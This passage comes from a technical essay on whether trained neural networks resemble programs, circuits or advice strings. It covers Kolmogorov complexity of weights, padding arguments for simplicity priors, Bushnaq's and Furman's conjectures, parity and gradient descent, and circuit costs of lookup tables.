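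Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their limits apply only when n is large enough, and that transformers might easily solve hard problems on short inputs. The constants in their proof are enormous at realistic sizes. For a window of 256,000 tokens, log n is about 18. A vector of 10,000 sixteen-bit numbers has 160,000 bits, which is c log n bits with c about 8,900, so a table for one vector has 2^160,000 rows. A circuit that follows the network's actual multiplications is far smaller, but its size is found by counting those multiplications and does not depend on the network being in TC0.

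Calling a single network "closer to P/poly than to P" is therefore only an analogy. It can be restated as two measurable claims: constants make up nearly all of the network's description, and producing those constants takes far more computation than using them.

Such claims depend on how a network's size is measured. Theorists often count neurons, but He and Papakonstantinou show that this can be misleading if the weights may have any number of digits. For a function of 20 bits, for example, the first ten bits can select one of 1,024 weights, and the binary digits of that weight are the truth table for the other ten bits. A second part of the network reads off the right digit. For a function of n bits, the number of neurons grows like 2^(n/2), whereas most functions need Boolean circuits with about 2^n/n gates. The saving disappears when the bits in the weights are counted, because 1,024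 weights of 1,024 digits contain 1,048,576 bits, the size of the full table. He and Papakonstantinou propose measuring a network by the total number of bits in its weights, and they prove that some functions need more than 2^n/(2n) bits once n is large.

Asymptotic theorems can still suggest where networks will struggle, but someone has to check at the sizes that matter.

### Code, data and a random seed

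Two terabytes of weights might have a much shorter description. A training run is itself a program. It takes training data and a random seed, and it outputs the weights w, so

K(w) ≤ |code| + |data| + |seed| + c,

where the bars stand for length in bits and c is a small constant for joining the parts. This is a case of a general rule that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c: running a program on some data cannot produce much more information than the program and the data contain. The replay has to be exact, down to the order in which the computer adds up rounded numbers.

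The bound is very tight before training starts. As *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out, the architecture and the random seed fully specify a network at that stage. A trillion random weights fill two terabytes, but a page of code with a 64-bit seed can regenerate them.

The weights can also keep a short description through a long training run. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained weights take up megabytes and produce superhuman play. Training added almost nothing to the weights' Kolmogorov complexity, K(w). Similarly, a few lines of code can generate random 8-bit sums as training data, so a network trained on them has weights with a short description whether it learned to carry digits or stored all 65,536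 answers. A low K(w) therefore does not show that a network follows a short rule when it runs.

Labelled images are an intermediate case. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe a sender and a receiver who share the images, the architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits only the labels, and the receiver repeats the training to obtain the same weights. The CIFAR-10 data set has 50,000 training images in ten categories, so its labels take about 166,000 bits. Sending ten million 32-bit weights directly would take 320 million bits, nearly 2,000 times as many.

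For language models, the training data are larger than the weights. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, trained models with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens. The weights take 3.2 billion bits at 32 bits each, and the text takes 32 billion bits at 16 bits per token. Prequential coding uses the model itself to compress the text. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes the next batch of text using the model's predictions, both train their copies on that batch, and they repeat this until the data run out. A token to which the model gave probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, so better predictions make the code shorter. The code would be shorter than the 32-bit weights only if it averaged less than 1.6 bits per token, and Qiu and colleagues found that it was longer.

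The bound is no better for larger models if the data grow in proportion. A common rule for compute-efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter. A trillion-weight model would then train on 20 trillion tokens, which take up about 42 terabytes at 17 bits each, compared with two terabytes for the weights at 16 bits each. The text would have to be compressed below 0.8 bits per token to take up less space than the weights. Even a perfect predictor needs bits to encode whatever is unpredictable in the text, and the total rises with every token. For models like these, the bound from code, data and seed is valid but weaker than the bound from the size of the weights. A much shorter description might exist, but no general method can find it, because K is not computable.

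The calculation does show that the information in the weights comes from the training text, apart from the code and the seed. Someone who already has the text needs only those two to specify the weights. The text contains names, dates and measurements that no known short program could generate, and it is the same for every question a user asks later, so it plays the part of the advice. This also weakens an argument that one commenter on Computational Complexity offered as a pedantic possibility, that a single Turing machine could produce the whole succession of models by running gradient descent on a larger network for each larger n. That machine would also need more text for each larger network, and the text is new information.

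Training keeps only part of what is in the data. Qiu and colleagues estimate how much using requential coding. A "student" model generates candidate training texts from a shared random seed, and a "teacher" model trained on real text chooses which candidates the student trains on. The code records only these choices, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about one bit per parameter, and larger models need fewer bits in total to reach the same loss. The code reproduces the student exactly but the teacher only approximately. Encoding a model can be prohibitively slow, so they calculated the length of the code without producing it.

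Every description based on replaying the training also leaves out running time. Finzi and colleagues estimate that training N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and someone who kept only the code, data and seed would have to repeat them to get an answer. Balcázar and colleagues' measure of the information in weights limits running time, and a limit of that sort rules out a replay. AlphaZero's weights contain very little information if running time is unlimited but may contain a lot if it is limited. A defender of the advice picture can therefore accept the bound on K(w) and still hold that the weights save their user an enormous computation.

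### Weights as a data structure

One commenter on Fortnow's post suggested that data structures are a better way to understand what networks do. A data structure is an arrangement of stored data that makes later questions quick to answer. In a sorted list of a million names, for instance, about 20 comparisons are enough to find any name. A data structure takes time to build, occupies space and takes time to answer each question. For a network, these correspond to training time, the size of the weights and the time for a forward pass. All three are finite quantities, so this description avoids the problem with asymptotic classes.

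The comparison between a trained network and a search through a sorted list is imperfect. The search reads about 20 entries and ignores the rest, while many networks use every weight for every token. The list's builder also knows its contents and can prove that the search works, whereas a network's builder has to find out by experiment what the network has stored. The network's answers are also often only approximately right.

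Another commenter described training as producing a "large finite blob" of valuable information that helps with a whole range of problems up to some large size, and saw nothing in it specific to one problem or one input length. The blob is an odd object for complexity theory because it also contains enough knowledge to write programs with loops, so part of what the finite string of weights stores is a uniform algorithm. For example, a model asked to add two numbers can write out the schoolbook addition program in a few dozen tokens. An ordinary computer running that program can then add million-digit numbers, which are far too long to fit in the model's context window.

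The advice picture can accommodate most of this. The definition of P/poly permits but does not require unrelated strings for different lengths, and the stricter definition that Balcázar and colleagues use makes one string serve every length up to n. Advice can also be general-purpose if the problem is general, such as "continue this text". But a single finite string that serves every length without limit adds no power in the sense of complexity theory. In that case, the advice picture is only a claim about computational resources, which data structures describe more directly.

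A more serious difference between the two descriptions is where the string comes from. Someone builds a data structure from data they have, whereas an advice string only has to exist, whether or not anyone can construct it.

### Advice that exists and advice that can be found

Cryptographers have dealt with this difference for decades. A hash function turns a message of any length into a string of n bits, and many security systems depend on nobody being able to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same hash. But there are only 2^n possible hashes and more than 2^n messages of up to n bits, so at least two of those messages must share a hash. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) explains that a short, fast program that prints a collision therefore always exists, because the two messages can be hard-coded into it. For SHA-1, a widely used function with 160-bit hashes, the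 program needs only 320 bits of data and an instruction to print them, but people may not know which 320 bits to write.

A definition that calls a hash function secure when no efficient program outputs a collision would thus make every hash function insecure. People mean that no efficient algorithm for finding collisions is "known to man", as Rogaway puts it, and that is not a mathematical property. Rogaway therefore changes the theorems. The usual theorem states that if an attack on some protocol exists, then a program that finds collisions exists, which is trivially true because such a program always exists. Rogaway instead gives an explicit procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a collision, so anyone who knows how to break the protocol also knows how to find a collision.

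The problem does not arise if attackers are uniform and n can grow without limit, because one finite program cannot contain a collision for every n. Rogaway still prefers fixed sizes, because the hash functions people use have fixed sizes. The networks people use also have fixed sizes.

*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) shows how a fast attack on a cipher can exist even if finding it is impractical. Cryptographers commonly conjectured that AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, has a security level of 2^128, meaning that no attack with a high chance of success takes much less than 2^128 steps. The paper gives strong evidence that faster attacks exist, both on AES-128 and on several other standard systems. These attacks don't threaten users, because finding and using one would take more than 2^128 steps, but the standard definition of security level counts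 only the steps needed to run an attack.

One of Bernstein and Lange's simpler examples contains a literal advice string. To tell AES output from random bits, the attacker encrypts the numbers 0 and 1, appends a short string s, applies the hash function MD5 and looks at the first bit of the result. Over all 2^128 keys, this bit is almost never exactly balanced between 0 and 1. A typical s gives an advantage over guessing of around 2^−65. By their formula, more than a thousand of the 2^60 possible 60-bit strings should give an advantage of at least 2^−62. Any of these would be better advice and would fit in eight bytes, but measuring an advantage that small by trial takes on the order of 2^124 encryptions for each candidate string.

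Bernstein and Lange consider several ways to repair the definitions and recommend against requiring attacks to be uniform. They favour measuring an attack by chip area as well as running time, and requiring it to be constructive. On their analysis, an attack is realistic when someone can produce it, and uniformity is a poor substitute for that condition.

The same condition applies to weights. A trillion 16-bit weights have 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings, and some of those settings contain collisions for hash functions that nobody has broken. The theorems that connect networks with P/poly cover all settings, but a training run of a million steps produces only a million of them, each computed from the one before and a batch of data. Training can use only advice that it can compute or that somebody has already found and put into the data. For example, researchers published the first SHA-1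 collision in 2017, after roughly 2^63 evaluations of the function. A network trained on a copy of that collision could memorize it without repeating the computation.

Gradient descent can also miss advice that is easy to write down, as when it fails to find weights that compute parity.

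## The view that training still favours short programs

A network's fixed size does not by itself rule out a preference for short programs. Researchers Lucius Bushnaq and Zach Furman both argue that fitting a large network to data resembles a limited form of Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over programs and gives short ones more weight. *Proof idea*, an early sketch by Bushnaq, proposes that Bayesian learning on a suitable network amounts to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory. It also proposes that gradient descent approximates this Bayesian learning with less computation.

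A Bayesian learner starts with a prior weight for every hypothesis. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, and it predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses. Nobody can do this for every possible setting of a trillion parameters. Gradient descent instead keeps a single setting and changes it slightly at each step.

### Padding a short program

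A program-length prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit. Bushnaq obtains the same preference from a prior that treats all programs equally. Take a universal machine that receives programs of exactly L bits, and give each of the 2^L programs the same weight. If a program needs only K bits, the machine never reads the other L − K, so they can take any values. There are 2^(L−K) ways to fill them, and the padded copies make up a share of

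2^(L−K) / 2^L = 2^(−K)

of all programs. This is the weight that Solomonoff's prior gives a K-bit program.

Suppose L is 20, a general rule needs 8 bits, and a list of stored answers needs 17. Of the 1,048,576 programs, 2^12 = 4,096 are padded copies of the rule and 2^3 = 8 are padded copies of the list. The rule therefore starts with 512 times as much weight as the list, and it keeps this advantage as long as both fit the data equally well.

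The size of the advantage depends on how freely the spare bits can vary. *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine* (2025) covers machines that accept only some paddings. If each spare bit multiplies the number of valid paddings by c, each extra bit of program divides the prior weight by c. Solomonoff's prior is the case where c is 2. If c is 1.5, the rule's advantage over the list falls from 512 to about 38. If the machine accepts only zeros as padding, c is 1 and the advantage disappears, because each program has a single copy.

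*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses the padding argument to limit prediction error. If a predictor gives the right answer probability p, its error is log2(1/p) bits. Copies of the short program hold at least 2^(−K) of the prior weight, so the learner's weighted average gives any sequence of answers at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the short program gives it. The learner's total error therefore exceeds the short program's by at most K bits, however many examples there are. If K is 1,000, the excess over a million predictions averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

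The same bound holds if the machine sets fixed limits on each program's running time and memory, provided the short program runs within them. These limits exclude short descriptions that take too long to run, such as a replay of AlphaZero's training.

Bushnaq's bound holds even when new inputs don't resemble old ones, so it covers a classifier that learns from outdoor photographs and then labels indoor ones. But it limits only the total error, so the classifier could make few errors on the outdoor photographs and still make most of its K bits of extra error on the indoor ones.

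### From counting programs to measuring volumes

For networks, Bushnaq replaces the number of padded programs with a volume. A setting of D weights is a point in D-dimensional space, and the prior is uniform over a cube W in that space. For a particular setting w*, let W_ε be the set of all settings whose log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε bits on every possible input. The cost of w* in bits is

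C(w*, ε) = −log2( volume of W_ε / volume of W ).

Let E(N) be the expected total error of a Bayesian learner on N examples, and let E*(N) be the error of the network with weights w*. Bushnaq proves that

E(N) ≤ C(w*, ε) + εN + E*(N).

The learner does as well as any single setting of the weights, apart from a one-time loss for locating that setting and a further loss of up to ε bits per example. The proof follows the one for programs, but integrates over weights instead of summing over programs.

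In a network with ten weights, one function might require three weights to lie within a particular 1/1,024 of their range, while the other seven can take any value and so act as padding. This function occupies 2^(−30) of the cube of possible weight settings, so specifying it takes 30 bits. A second function that requires the same precision from all ten weights takes 100 bits and occupies 2^70 times less volume.

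Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, studies a similar volume. It measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the permitted error ε approaches zero. The rate is roughly ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In a model without redundant weights, λ is half the number of weights, and redundancy lowers it. The theory averages errors over the distribution that supplied the training data, whereas Bushnaq requires agreement on every input. His condition is stricter because it also covers unfamiliar inputs, so it leaves a smaller volume and a larger C.

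The network bound shows that Bayesian learning favours functions with large volumes. It applies to any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and does not involve programs. Bushnaq's conclusion also requires showing that functions with short programs have large volumes.

### Bushnaq's two conjectures

Switching from one universal machine to another adds only a fixed number of bits to the error bound, because the new machine can run a simulator of the old one, though this takes somewhat more time and memory. Bushnaq asks whether the same holds for switching between a universal machine and a network, and states a conjecture for each direction.

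The first conjecture is that a bounded universal machine can cheaply imitate a network's prior. For any setting w*, the error of a learner that averages over programs would satisfy

E_programs(N) ≤ C(w*, ε) + K(network) + (ε + ε′)N + E*(N),

where K(network) is the length of a program that simulates the architecture and ε′ allows for rounding. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, since a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any chosen precision.

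Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove a similar result for machines without time or memory limits in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. Their theorem covers computable models whose probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and stay above some minimum. For each such model, they construct one machine that picks random weights from the prior and generates data from them. The machine starts with a coarse region of weight space and picks successively smaller regions within it as it generates more data. This keeps the total rounding error to at most π²/6, so the machine gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's own Bayesian probability. Solomonoff's prior includes this machine, so it predicts at most a constant number of bits worse than Bayesian learning on the model.

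That result gives program-based learning the advantages of networks. Bushnaq's argument about training needs the reverse, his second conjecture, that a network can cheaply imitate a bounded universal machine's prior. For any program p with length K(p) and total error E_p(N), a Bayesian learner on the network would satisfy

E_network(N) ≤ K(p) + C(machine) + εN + E_p(N),

where C(machine) is the cost in bits of weights that simulate the machine. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with a network would be almost like changing programming languages.

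Bushnaq thinks the second conjecture is false for arbitrary architectures, because many cannot simulate a universal machine. He doubts, for instance, that a uniform prior over polynomials resembles one over programs. *Proof idea* had already suggested that in ordinary feed-forward networks, which have no loops, the learning coefficient would be related to something more like circuit size. Program length would become relevant for recurrent networks and for transformers that feed their output back in as input. So even on Bushnaq's account, a single forward pass need not favour short programs.

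A transformer with chain of thought can simulate a bounded universal machine. Bushnaq at first thought that this would be enough, but he explains the difficulty in a comment under *From SLT to AIT*. If the transformer stores each bit of a program in one ReLU neuron, a short program leaves many neurons unused, and they must not disturb the computation. A very negative bias keeps an unused neuron switched off, and its other weights can then take almost any value. But the bias is no longer free, and the other weights must stay small enough not to overwhelm it.

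The advantage of short programs depends on how many settings of an unused neuron are harmless. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons for storing a program. Each neuron in use requires one bit, and 90 per cent of the settings of an unused neuron are harmless. Each unused neuron then requires log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. A 100-bit program leaves 900 neurons unused, so it requires about 237 bits in total. If only half of the settings were harmless, an unused neuron would require as many bits as one in use, and a 100-bit program would have no advantage over a 1,000-bit program. Bushnaq's attempts at a proof kept producing a factor greater than 1 in front of K(p). He has not ruled out a cleverer construction, but the conjecture remains unproved for these transformers.

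One objection, raised in a reply to *Proof idea*, is that program length may not be central. In the standard theory, Kolmogorov complexity enters the error bound only because theorists choose a prior that contains it. With continuous weights, the prior affects only a constant term, while the main term grows like λ log N, where λ is the learning coefficient. The padding argument partly answers this objection by deriving a program-length prior from a uniform one, but for networks that derivation needs the second conjecture.

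### Choosing a prior or penalizing large weights

A designer can also give a transformer a program-length prior directly. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, store a program in the vectors of some extra input tokens and set the remaining weights to act as an interpreter for it. They give weights that encode a program z the prior probability 2^(−|z|) and all other weights probability zero. They prove that as the network's size limits grow, the best achievable compression approaches that of the best program, up to a constant. Developers do not normally train transformers with this prior.

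Ordinary training includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves a connection between small weights and short programs for fixed-precision looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. If K is the length of the shortest program for a function, the smallest total weight that lets such a network compute the function approaches K / log2 K, in units of the smallest nonzero weight. The logarithm appears because the position of a nonzero weight in a large matrix also carries about log2 K bits of information.

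The theorem applies in the limit of very long programs. For a program of about a million bits, the formula gives 52,000 nonzero weights, but the matrix in Musat's explicit construction would need roughly 390,000. The theorem also compares only the best solutions and does not cover how training finds them.

Musat's results for random weights are less favourable to Bushnaq's view. They concern looped transformers whose weights are drawn independently, as the network grows without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small total weight approaches zero. If that expected number stays finite, almost every network produces no output. A program-length prior needs a fair chance of drawing small programs that produce output, so the link between small weights and short programs does not easily extend to the whole prior. Musat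 calls these results partial and leaves open whether a useful prior over programs could still arise when the number of nonzero weights keeps growing.

### Furman's definition of a program

Furman argued in January 2026 that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple algorithms that explain the data. He relies more on findings from trained networks than on theorems about priors. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, a neuron that responds to dog heads receives strong connections from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies feed into a car detector, and many of the network's thousand categories share the same edge detectors. Furman also cites small networks that switch from memorized sums to a general method late in training, a change researchers call grokking.

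Furman's indirect evidence includes an experiment in which the same image network learned either real labels or random ones. It fitted the training data in both cases, but could classify new images only after learning the real labels. Furman argues that a short program fits the real labels, while only something like a table fits the random ones. He also notes that networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations, as if they were converging on a small set of good solutions.

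Furman defines a program as a composition of simple pieces that each depend on only a few inputs. A Turing machine's rule reads one square of the tape, and a logic gate takes two or three bits. For functions of bits, this definition leads directly to Boolean circuits, which Furman regards as equivalent to other models of computation. The equivalence holds for functions with a fixed number of inputs. Over all input lengths, however, a circuit family can be non-uniform, and its circuits grow with the input even for tasks such as addition, where a program stays the same size.

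Under this definition, a network can learn a "program" that works only up to a certain input length. The definition therefore leaves open whether networks resemble programs or circuits, and shifts the question to whether they build their answers from reusable parts or store them separately.

The definition does not quite separate those two cases either. Furman says that pieces with access to every input would amount to lookup tables, but small gates can also implement a table. The table circuits in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof would still be tables if they were built entirely from two-input gates. The addition circuit differs from them in its small size, which comes from reusing the carries. Furman emphasizes reuse and compactness, so his hypothesis is closer to a claim that training favours small circuits than to Bushnaq's claim about short programs.

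Furman presents program synthesis as a hypothesis and names two gaps in it. First, no one can say precisely where one program ends and another begins in a continuous space of weights, since a smooth path can connect two networks that work in quite different ways. Second, no one has explained how small local steps find good programs when an exhaustive search would take exponential time. He also acknowledges that researchers have rarely explained a network's workings completely and clearly.

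### Fixed-size circuits

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, rejects the comparison with Solomonoff induction altogether. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticized an argument that AI systems will scheme against their developers, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, disputed the criticism in the comments. Belrose objected that training searches over the parameters of one arithmetic circuit of fixed structure, size and running time, not over Turing machines or circuits of different lengths, so neither program-length nor circuit-size priors apply. Hubinger replied that it was "trivially easy" to modify the formalism to cover only fixed-size algorithms, and Belrose asked for an example.

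According to the padding argument, short programs still receive more weight even when every program has length L and the bounded machine gives each the same memory and time. Hubinger used the same idea informally when he compared learning a straight line with memorizing points on it. Very many programs compute the line, since one can take the shortest and add comments or other unused bits. This counts against the impression that there are more ways to memorize the points because a memorizing program can give any answers elsewhere.

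Padding also favours small circuits. Suppose every circuit has exactly 100 gates and 16 inputs, and 16 bits describe each gate, two for its type and seven for each of its two connections. Nothing reads the output of an unused gate, so its 16 bits can take any values. Each gate a function doesn't need multiplies the number of circuits for that function by 2^16, or 65,536. The 88-gate adder leaves 12 gates unused, while a function that needs 98 gates leaves two, so the adder has 2^160 times as many circuits. A uniform prior over circuits of one fixed size thus acts as a circuit-size prior.

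Hubinger is therefore right that a fixed size and running time do not exclude a preference for simplicity, but they do not guarantee one either. For example, a device could have 256 weights, one for each 8-bit input, and answer yes if the weight for that input is positive. Every weight determines an answer, so the device has no padding. Under a uniform prior that is symmetric around zero, all 2^256 yes-or-no functions occupy the same volume of weight space. After seeing the answers for 200 inputs, a Bayesian learner would still give yes and no equal probability on each of the other 56.

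Real networks lie somewhere between this table and a universal machine with free padding, depending on their architecture. Belrose's point about fixed structure still holds in this form: a result about one prior applies to networks only if someone shows that the relevant volumes match. Hubinger agreed that Solomonoff induction is wrong in many ways as a model of training, and wanted to replace it with the prior closest to deep learning that is still simple enough to analyse. Belrose suggested the neural network Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that an extremely wide network computes when its weights are random. Hubinger welcomed the suggestion but said that such a prior was hard to connect to high-level properties such as deception.

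The two agree that networks have some preference for simplicity. In another comment, Belrose described research into how networks are biased towards simple functions, and added that this was not simplicity in Solomonoff's sense.

### Simplicity in networks without loops

Chris Mingard and colleagues tested for such a preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Nature Communications, 2025). According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), they drew random weights for fully connected ReLU networks and recorded which Boolean functions the networks computed. Simple functions came up more often, and the result depended little on the distribution of the weights. This is direct evidence that the volumes in Bushnaq's bound are larger for simple functions, at least in small feed-forward networks.

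The evidence is weaker for a preference for short programs in particular. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so experiments have to use a computable substitute, such as the length of a compressed file. *Solomonoff induction* argues that even if Kolmogorov complexity were an objective measure of simplicity, any predictor that people can actually run must correspond to some computable measure of description length. On small truth tables, a regular function can score as simple on several such measures.

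Theorems about networks without loops relate simplicity to circuit size rather than program length. Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the smallest weight norm of a residual network, a standard feed-forward design, to the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that approximates the same function. Another 2025 paper, by Mingard and colleagues, shows that in two-layer networks with weights of −1, 0 or 1, the corresponding measure is the size of a formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of cases joined by OR, each an AND of conditions on the inputs. Such a formula needs 512 cases to test whether ten bits contain an odd number of ones, whereas a program needs only a short loop. The measure of simplicity therefore depends on the architecture, and program length appears in Musat's theorem because the network can loop.

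The link between simplicity and accuracy on new data must be argued separately. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that classical learning theory proved such a link for simple classes of models. Newer accounts, which apply simplicity to individual models, lack a comparable proof. Bushnaq's bound partly fills this gap by relating the volume of a single function to future errors, but it applies only to a Bayesian learner. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* also discusses work that traces the preference for simplicity to ReLU units and finds that this preference suits image classification better than tabular data. If so, the preference is a property of a common network design and helps only with some problems.

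### Solutions that gradient descent cannot reach

The researchers Dmitry Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni, who discussed an early version of the argument with Bushnaq, object to its step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. A Bayesian learner considers every setting of the weights at once, but gradient descent has to reach a solution through a series of small improvements. It can therefore miss a compact solution that no such series reaches.

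Their example is parity. Each input has, say, 50 bits, and the label records whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. A program for this needs only a short loop and 50 bits to identify the subset. A circuit needs fewer than 200 gates, because 49 exclusive-or operations are enough and each takes four gates. Parity is therefore simple under both a program-length prior and a circuit-size prior. It is even easy to learn with Gaussian elimination. Each example gives one linear equation about the subset, about 60 random examples almost always determine it, and solving the equations takes at most a few hundred thousand bit operations.

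Gradient descent gets almost no information from the same examples. A guess that is wrong about a single bit of the subset agrees with the labels half the time, no more often than a guess that is wrong about every bit. If the labels are +1 and −1 and training minimizes squared error, the hidden subset affects the gradient only through correlations between the labels and functions that the current weights determine. The 2^50 possible parity functions are uncorrelated with one another, so if a function is scaled to have an average square of 1, its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. Their average is therefore at most 2^(−50), and a typical correlation is about 2^(−25), or three in a hundred million. Distinguishing a correlation that small from sampling noise takes around 2^50 examples, about a million billion.

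If the subset has only three bits, there are 19,600 candidates and a typical correlation is around one in 140, which is much easier to detect. The difficulty therefore depends on how much a partial solution lowers the loss, which program length does not measure.

Vaintrob concludes that training favours efficient solutions only among small changes to the network's current solution. He expects the solutions it finds to be more modular than the most compact ones, because separate parts can improve independently. He also allows that a network that had learned enough language and logic could solve a parity problem indirectly, by reasoning about it. Bushnaq agrees that what gradient descent can find matters a great deal, and describes the simple version of his own argument as a first approximation. *Proof idea* lists parity among the problems that Bayesian learning can solve but gradient descent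 cannot.

Hänni also doubted that the success of deep learning is much evidence about Bayesian learning on networks. The two procedures differ so much that one could generalize well and the other badly. A practical attempt to sample from the Bayesian distribution might also get stuck near its starting point, and so behave more like gradient descent than like exact Bayesian sampling.

In answer to the search problem, Furman tentatively suggests that programs with shared parts may lie close together in weight space, with simple programs along the way to more complicated ones, so that training can build a solution in stages. The parity problem on 50 bits has no such stages, because a partly correct subset of the bits predicts no better than chance, but many natural problems may have them. For instance, recognizing wheels helps somewhat in recognizing cars.

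Shaw and colleagues found the same obstacle when the training objective rewarded short descriptions. They built a transformer by hand for an algorithmic task, and the objective correctly favoured this solution, which was highly compressible and generalized well. But standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find a solution of such low complexity.

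## What a lookup table costs as a program, as a circuit and in a fixed set of weights

Whether training favours short programs depends partly on the resources needed for the usual alternative, which is to store answers one by one in a lookup table. A single stored answer adds about as much to the size of a program as to the size of a circuit. The large differences come from loops, running time and the fact that developers fix a network's size before training starts. A common argument holds that lookup tables need many resources in programs and few in networks, because every stored answer makes a program longer, whereas a network has its billions of weights anyway. That conclusion is sometimes right, though the argument overlooks how similar the two are for a single answer.

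### One stored exception

Suppose a rule correctly answers a yes-or-no question for every 20-bit input except one. A program that uses the rule has to store that input and its answer, like the wrong sum hard-coded into the addition program. This takes about 21 bits, or n + 1 bits for n-bit inputs, plus a fixed line of code.

A circuit can recognize the same input with a chain of gates. Up to 20 NOT gates invert the bits that should be 0, 19 AND gates check that all 20 bits match, and one more gate overrides the rule's answer if they do. Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, note that hard-coding one answer therefore takes at most 2n gates, or 40 in this case. (Their formal definition allows only NAND gates, which output 0 exactly when both inputs are 1. With those, the constant is somewhat larger than 2.)

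The extra bits and extra gates needed for an exception both grow in proportion to n. Bits and gates are different units, but a prior can convert each into a penalty. For one exception, a program-length prior divides the rule's weight by about 2^21, or two million, while a circuit-size prior that halves the weight for each gate could divide it by as much as 2^40, or a trillion. The penalty for a single exception is therefore no smaller for a circuit than for a program.

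These figures assume that the rule must stay correct on every other input. Training checks only the inputs in the training data, and ten bits are enough in principle to distinguish one of 1,000 training inputs from the rest. The stored test may then also match many inputs outside the training data, and the network would get those wrong.

### Long lists and full tables

A large set of exceptions takes fewer bits and gates per exception than a small one. A program could list 1,000 exceptions to the rule in 20,000 bits, storing only the inputs because each exception reverses the rule's answer. But the order of the list doesn't matter, and there are only about 2^11,500 ways to choose 1,000 of the 2^20 inputs, so about 11,500 bits are enough. A circuit that recognized each exception separately would need about 40,000 gates, but the exceptions can share most of them. About 4,100 gates can recognize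 every possible first and second half of an input. Each exception then needs one AND gate to join its two halves and one OR gate to add it to the list, which brings the total for the circuit to about 6,100 gates.

A full table for 20-bit inputs has 2^20 = 1,048,576 answers. If they follow no pattern, a program needs about that many bits to store them. A circuit needs far fewer gates than that. *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions* (Frandsen and Miltersen, 2005) covers results going back to Claude Shannon and Oleg Lupanov, which show that the hardest function of n bits takes about 2^n/n gates when n is large. For 20 bits, this is about 52,000 gates. Putting n = 20 into the paper's detailed counts gives a range of about 47,000 to 160,000.

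The lower figure comes from a counting argument like Arora and Barak's. Frandsen and Miltersen translate a circuit of s gates into a list of instructions with s operations and s + 1 fetches. Each fetch names an input or an earlier result, which takes about log2(n + s) bits. The whole list takes at most

(s + 1)(7 + log2(n + s)) bits,

and this must be at least 2^n if circuits of that size are to cover all 2^(2^n) functions. Each gate thus accounts for roughly 20 bits of the table, mostly through the choice of where its inputs come from. That explains why a circuit has about n times fewer gates than the table has bits, and it gives circuits no special talent for memorizing.

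The upper figure comes from Lupanov's construction. For 20 bits, it arranges the answers in a grid with 128 rows and 8,192 columns, where seven input bits select the row and thirteen select the column. It then cuts the grid into 16 strips of eight rows. Within a strip, each column is one of only 256 possible eight-bit patterns, so many of the 8,192 columns are identical, even if the table as a whole has no regularity. The circuit can treat identical columns as one, and it uses 160,000 gates in total.

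### Loops and running time

A circuit needs a separate copy of a loop's body for each pass, as in the schoolbook adder, so a billion passes require a billion copies. A program contains the body once and needs only about 30 extra bits to store the count, 10^9, in binary. It doesn't need those bits if the loop stops when some condition holds.

In the textbook chapter *Modeling running time* (2019), the loop that tests whether a string has an odd number of ones uses four NAND operations per bit. Unrolling the loop for a million-bit string gives a circuit of about four million gates.

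Program length also doesn't measure running time, whereas a circuit's size is its running time, because evaluating the circuit means computing every gate once.

Copying the loop body works directly only if each pass reads and writes the same places in memory whatever the input is. A Turing machine's head usually moves differently on different inputs, so the grid construction has gates for every square at every step, or about t² gates for a run of t steps. Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer found a much smaller circuit, whose size is proportional to t log t. *Circuit Complexity / Counting Problems* (Beame and Pentney, 2004) gives the proof.

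The idea is to convert the machine into an oblivious one, whose head movements depend only on the length of the input. We can treat the head as fixed and the tape as sliding past it. The converted machine stores the tape in blocks that double in size with distance from the head, and it leaves spare room in each block so that small movements disturb only the nearest ones. It reorganizes the i-th block about once every 2^i steps, and each reorganization takes time proportional to 2^i. The work at each block size therefore takes time proportional to t, and there are about log t block sizes, so the total is proportional to t log t. Since the schedule is the same for all inputs of a given length, the circuit needs gates only for the squares in use at each step.

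### Searching or storing the answers

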